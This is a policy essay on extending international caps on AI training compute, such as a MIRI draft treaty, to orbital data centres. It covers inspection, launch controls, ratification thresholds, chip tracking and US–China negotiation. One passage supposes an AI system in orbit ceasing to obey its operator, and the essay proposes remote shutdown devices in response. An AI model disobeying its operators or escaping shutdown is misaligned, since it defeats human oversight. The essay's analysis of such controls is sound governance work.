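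## What a cap on AI computing would need in order to cover orbit

Most proposals for limiting AI computing rely on inspectors who can visit a data centre on the ground, count the chips and watch how the operators use them. Nobody can do that aboard a satellite, so a cap designed for the ground would not work in orbit without changes, even if the governments involved wanted it to.

### What current proposals provide

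*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed draft agreements. It has fifteen articles, each with an explanation of the reasoning behind it. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

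The draft limits how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, can go into training a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

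The draft treaty does not mention computing in orbit, and its commentary cites the Outer Space Treaty only as a precedent for how states amend and leave treaties. The draft's rules would probably still apply to satellites, because each party must prevent forbidden work within its "borders and jurisdictions", and a state keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers. One satellite could easily exceed the limit of 16 chips. In *escape velocity*, an essay on AI policy after data centres leave the Earth, Leicht expects each satellite to carry a rack of dozens of chips.

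No satellite could meet the draft's rules for declared facilities. Inspectors must have physical access to each site, for example by being able to get there from an international airport within 12 hours. Parties may not spread chips over too many sites to monitor, and they must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. These rules come close to banning AI data centres from orbit. Scher and colleagues might be content with that, but a ban that follows from a rule about airports would be easy to dispute. The draft gives the 12-hour journey only as an example, and a government with satellites in orbit could argue that remote monitoring is enough access.

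*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill in the US Congress, does not mention orbit either. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. Support in Congress was unclear when the sponsors announced the bill in September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A law of this kind could apply to SpaceX's satellites without naming them, because it would bind the company.

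The research on verification has a similar gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Seven of the eight proposals rely on inspectors at the site. The tables include satellites as a way to watch the ground, but have no category for rocket launches or chips in orbit.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and preventing the misuse of monitored ones. Orbit should make hidden chips easier to find. On the ground, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but smaller ones can pass for ordinary buildings. A satellite orbits in the open, and the size of its solar panels limits how much power its chips can draw. Preventing misuse would be harder in orbit, because every satellite in a constellation has its own power supply. On the ground,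 the last resort is to cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

### Lessons that others have drawn from space law

In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) uses the Outer Space Treaty to argue that rival powers could agree on rules for AI. The treaty's drafters did not try to anticipate everything, and Harding considers this a strength because it gave the world a basic framework before anyone landed on the Moon. The essay covers neither the Moon Agreement nor the Artemis Accords.

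Harding is right that governments that distrust each other can quickly agree on a short text with modest aims. But the Outer Space Treaty was easy to accept partly because it left states free to do most of what they wanted. A cap has to stop someone from doing something valuable, so its text would have to include the numerical limit, which is the main point. Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for private companies, although Harding writes that the treaty does not account for them. That article is probably the most useful part of the treaty for anyone who wants to limit computing in orbit.

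Vishal Sharma's JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) proposes that the United Nations designate some orbits as an "International Data Commons", where no country or company could control essential computing alone. This resembles the common heritage principle and would probably meet the same resistance. It would also conflict with the control that the Outer Space Treaty gives each state over the satellites it registers. Sharma's more practical proposal is for hardware aboard each satellite to send cryptographic proof that the operator is following the rules, so that nobody would have to board the satellite to check.

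Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed in 1963 covered tests in outer space but left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. With AI computing, inspectors can visit a data centre on the ground but not one in orbit, so negotiators who followed the 1963 example and exempted what was hardest to inspect would leave orbit out.

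### Which chips the cap would reach

The Moon Agreement and the Accords both define their scope largely by place, and neither covers low Earth orbit. A cap would do better to define its scope by chips, operators and states. It could apply to any chip that a party's companies make, own, operate or launch, and to any satellite that a party registers, wherever the chip or satellite is.

Suppose a company in the Gulf buys American chips, launches them from New Zealand and registers the satellite in Luxembourg. Under the Outer Space Treaty, these governments could argue about which was the "appropriate" one to supervise it. Under the broader clause, each government that had joined the cap would have its own duty. Overlapping duties would cause some disputes, but it would be worse if no government were responsible. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as good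 launch sites for the sunniest orbits, and expects launch companies to shop around for favourable terms.

A cap with a broad scope would achieve little without rules that satellite operators can follow. A ban on large groups of chips in orbit would be the easiest rule to check, since inspectors could look for chips before launch, but it would be the hardest for SpaceX and the American government to accept. The alternative is to inspect and seal each satellite on the ground, then rely on equipment that reports what the chips are doing and can switch them off.

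That equipment is not ready. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues expected secure controls built into chips to take another two to five years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a design that might be quicker, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and can restrict what it does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Nobody could fit it to chips already in orbit.

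Leicht reaches the same conclusion from the American government's point of view. American courts would still have jurisdiction over the satellites, but officials could not send anyone to unplug them. If a company stopped obeying orders, or an AI system stopped obeying the company, the government could only appeal to the company or shoot down its satellites. Leicht therefore wants launches allowed only if the satellites can be shut down remotely, perhaps with a device that turns the chips off if they lose contact with the ground. But whoever controlled the shutdown system would have great power over the economy, so governments would need to agree in advance on who could use it.

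Orbit suits a limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of limit is promising as a way to let operators run models but not train large ones. Today's laser links already have roughly that effect, because they are far too slow for large-scale training. The MIRI draft restricts training but lets people keep running existing models, so a constellation with slow links might comply without much change. Inspectors could check the laser equipment before launch.

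This advantage may not last. Google wants to fly satellites close together with much faster links between them, and researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections. Starcloud trained a model in orbit in December 2025, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*, though on a satellite of only 60 kilograms. Scher and colleagues also concede that a limit on training is no longer enough once a model is dangerous just to run.

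### A number now or a promise to agree later

The Moon Agreement left its mining rules to a future conference, and American critics objected to committing themselves to terms they had not seen. A cap on AI computing could set a numerical limit from the start, but the same limit would soon allow more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start.

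Their draft deals with this by setting initial thresholds and a procedure for changing them, and by restricting research into more efficient training. A technical body proposes new thresholds, and its director can impose one immediately in an emergency. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

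For those two governments, this avoids the main fault of the Moon Agreement's promise to negotiate, since they would know the starting limit and could block any change. Other parties would be worse off than under the Moon Agreement. The council could amend the entire agreement by itself and bind every party, whereas an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty binds only the states that accept it. A party that disliked an amendment could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable.

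Governments without a council seat might accept this if they had few chips to lose. France, Japan or the Gulf states would presumably want more protection, such as a rule that the council must ask them before moving the limit outside a fixed range.

### Who writes it

Earlier treaties suggest that the United States and China would both have to help draft the agreement, because powerful states have rarely given up something valuable under rules that others wrote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts this and presents the agreement as a bargain between the two countries that others join later. A private organisation's draft can still save negotiators time, as the Austrian draft did in the Moon talks, but officials in Washington and Beijing would surely rewrite it.

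Governments should also consult the companies early. The American delegation to the Moon talks included nobody with mining experience, and the reaction of business came as a surprise. SpaceX's engineers know better than any diplomat whether a seal would survive a launch. But SpaceX would have a strong interest in a weak limit, so governments would need independent engineers to check what it told them.

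### When the cap takes effect

The MIRI draft does not specify how many states must ratify it before it takes effect. A clause modelled on the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold would work badly here, as an example shows.

In Forethought's slow forecast, SpaceX makes 1,095 Starship flights in 2031 and puts about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. At 150 tonnes a flight, SpaceX can lift about 164,000 tonnes that year. Suppose that China makes 110 flights with a rocket of the same capacity and that all other launch powers together lift 1,500 tonnes. China would have to progress fast to make that many flights, since its rocket may not exist by then. Under these assumptions, the United States has 90 per cent of the world's capacity to launch data centres, China has 9 per cent and the rest have 1 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone fills their rockets with data centres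 and that the other launch powers are all American partners.

| States that join | Share of launch capacity under the cap | Computing launched that year outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Only states without rockets | 0% | 4.4 gigawatts |
| United States alone | 90% | 0.44 gigawatts |
| United States and its partners | 91% | 0.40 gigawatts |
| United States and China | 99% | 0.04 gigawatts |

Like the Moon Agreement, a cap would cover nothing if only states without rockets ratified it, even a hundred of them. If it instead required ratification by states responsible for two thirds of what is launched into orbit, the United States could meet that condition by itself. The cap could then take effect without China, which an entry condition ought to prevent. The United States would fall below two thirds only if China launched about half as much as the United States. The Montreal Protocol also required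 eleven ratifications, but adding that rule would not help much, because ten states without rockets could join the United States.

In this example, a threshold of 95 per cent would require both countries. Naming them would be simpler, as the Outer Space Treaty did with its three depositaries. Each would then have a veto, but each already has one in practice, since neither is likely to accept a limit that does not bind the other.

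The percentages also understate the gaps because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, not on their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so the 0.4 gigawatts that China launches in the example would equal about 400,000 H100s. On the ground, with fast connections, that many chips could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit in about 40 minutes. Laser links in orbit would be too slow for this for now, but a cap that covers 91 per cent of launches would still leave out enough hardware to defeat its purpose.

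### What joining earns

The Accords offer a chance to work with NASA, and the Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders with a trade ban. The MIRI draft uses access to AI chips as both an incentive to join and a penalty for staying out. Parties may buy chips and keep using them under supervision, while sales to other states are forbidden by default. Scher and colleagues also suggest security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as a further measure.

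A ban on selling chips is probably easier to enforce than a ban on buying AI services from a satellite, because a chatbot's answer doesn't show where the model ran. The threat to deny chips to outsiders is also fairly credible, because doing so protects members from the danger that made them sign, although their chip companies would lose customers. Under the draft, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

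The United States could also refuse to launch data centres for companies from states that had not joined. For now, those companies would have few other ways to reach orbit. This pressure would work on almost every state except China, which has its own rockets and is building its own chip industry.

China's main reward for accepting a cap would have to be an equivalent limit on the United States. China also has something to bargain with. Leicht notes that it has a near monopoly on solar panels and the equipment for making them, and orbital data centres would need enormous numbers of panels.

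### Whether to act before the satellites are up

*In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) warns American policymakers that they have a "narrowing window" to set rules for data in orbit. Investors are part of the reason it is narrowing. SpaceX raised $85 billion when it first sold shares to the public in 2026, and Gulf funds reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion worth. According to *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026), SpaceX promoted the sale with the idea of orbital data centres, even though nobody was sure how to cool large ones. The shareholders now have a reason to oppose a cap, and some are governments that would be asked to join it.

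The Space Review's commentary calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centres until states have agreed on an international framework that gives poorer countries a say. It argues that those countries probably could not rely on renting computing in orbit, because American pressure led commercial satellite operators to stop selling images of the conflict between Iran and the United States. The worry is reasonable, but a moratorium needs the consent of the states that launch, just as a treaty does. In the Moon Agreement negotiations, developing countries had to give up their demand for a moratorium to get any agreement.

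Acting early also carries the risk that governments will not join. Most saw no reason to ratify the Moon Agreement while mining was decades away. Orbital computing is much closer than mining was then, since companies have real plans and a licence, but they still have very few chips in space.

A cap would become politically harder to adopt once companies and investors depended on data-centre satellites, but the satellites already in orbit would be a smaller obstacle. Each should last about five years, so a rule that applied only to new launches would reach nearly all computing in orbit within about that time. The first steps could therefore be small. When the United States or China registers a satellite, it could declare how many AI chips are aboard, and each country could require a shutdown device as a condition of launch. Both steps are possible without a cap, which would be much harder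 to enforce if they were not in place.

### Three routes to an agreement

States could negotiate a UN treaty open to all. This would give countries without rockets a voice, as The Space Review recommends, and nobody could say that one power had written the rules for itself. But COPUOS decides by consensus, and the United States sees no need for further binding agreements on fundamental issues. States could avoid this obstacle by taking a text to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but the resulting treaty might have a hundred parties and still cover no launches. Its members could refuse to host receiving stations, though Leicht thinks companies would move them elsewhere.

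The United States could instead write a text with its partners, as it did with the Artemis Accords. It already has a domestic model in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes the White House accord's internal safety controls, oversight teams and outside audits, and says that nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act.

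A non-binding text could quickly spread useful practices, such as declaring chips before launch or testing shutdown devices, but it is much less suited to a cap. States sign the Accords readily because they give up little, whereas a government would not hold back its own companies for long if China had not made the same promise. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

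That leaves a core agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join later. It would cover 99 per cent of launches in the example, and the two countries lead the world in AI. Scher and colleagues expect the two to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. They also warn that a bilateral agreement without global enforcement would gain only a couple of years before another country caught up. MIRI has since argued that the coalition need not include every country, as long as it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

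An agreement between the United States and China is in theory the most effective route, but it also depends most on a change of policy. In the summer of 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to use a meeting planned for September to gain time on AI safety. In early November Mahmood reported that American policymakers wanted an agreement with China, but only after extending their lead in AI, then six to twelve months, to as much as two years. They hope that tighter export controls will persuade Beijing to settle before its position gets worse.

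China may be open to talks, since its top intelligence official has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule. But it is also developing its Three-Body constellation as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures*, a paper from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia. Chinese officials would be reluctant to let American inspectors examine such satellites before launch, and the Pentagon would feel the same about its own.

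Mahmood doubts that the American strategy can work, because past agreements on strategic arms were between equals or came after one side had concluded that it could not win. This is a serious objection, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an exception. The treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, allowed Japan fewer large warships than Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this for a time, then gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. An unequal limit on computing might be just as fragile, and a longer American lead would make it harder for Washington to accept an equal one.

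Daley examines a more modest agreement, in which the two countries would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other check them. Both could continue development, but each would be less likely to be taken by surprise. The agreement requires that neither country exp
ects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that did would have little reason to give warning. Extending it to orbit would require a list of satellites with AI chips and some way to confirm what they were doing. Such an agreement would still be much easier to negotiate than a cap, and it would produce the inventory that a cap needs.

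### Where the comparison with the Moon breaks down

Unlike the Moon Agreement, a cap on computing would threaten investments companies have already made and would matter at once if it failed. The experience of the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to how governments would treat a cap, though it is still useful for understanding how they react to vague commitments and supranational authorities.

The purpose is also different, because a cap on AI is supposed to protect the states that accept it, while a state that gave up lunar mining would lose a profit so that others could share it. Whether this protection makes agreement easier depends on what the states believe. Suppose a government values being first to superintelligence at 1 and thinks the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whose harm is c on the same scale. The attempt is then worth 0.9 − 0.1c on average, which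 is negative if c is more than 9. If the catastrophe is human extinction, most people would consider it more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so such a government should hold back.

But if a rival will make the same attempt anyway, holding back gives up the prize without removing the danger. Each government then wants to stop if the other stops, so verification matters more than penalties. This is more hopeful than the situation with lunar resources, where each state would have preferred to mine while others obeyed the rules. But it holds only if leaders take the danger seriously, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand might still see the cap mainly as a loss.

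AI chips come from a handful of factories on Earth, which is the difference that helps a cap most. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors track each chip from the factory to its final place of use, they can track chips bound for satellites the same way. The MIRI draft already requires 14 days' notice and approval before any large group of chips moves, and loading them onto a rocket would presumably count as a move.

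A cap could therefore cover orbit without a new space treaty. It would need a sentence stating that launching a chip counts as transferring it, and inspectors at a small number of launch sites. The negotiators would not have to work through COPUOS, which decides by consensus, or agree on who owns what in space. Lunar resources could not be controlled this way, because they were already on the Moon and no supplier on Earth could withhold them.

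Chip tracking has weak points too. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The rest include chips in China and others with unidentified owners. China also makes its own chips. Mahmood puts its output of AI computing at about 4 per cent of the American level, so an agreement among the other chip-making countries could restrain most computing in orbit for a few years. As China's output grows relative to America's, control over chips will depend on China's consent as much as control over launches does.
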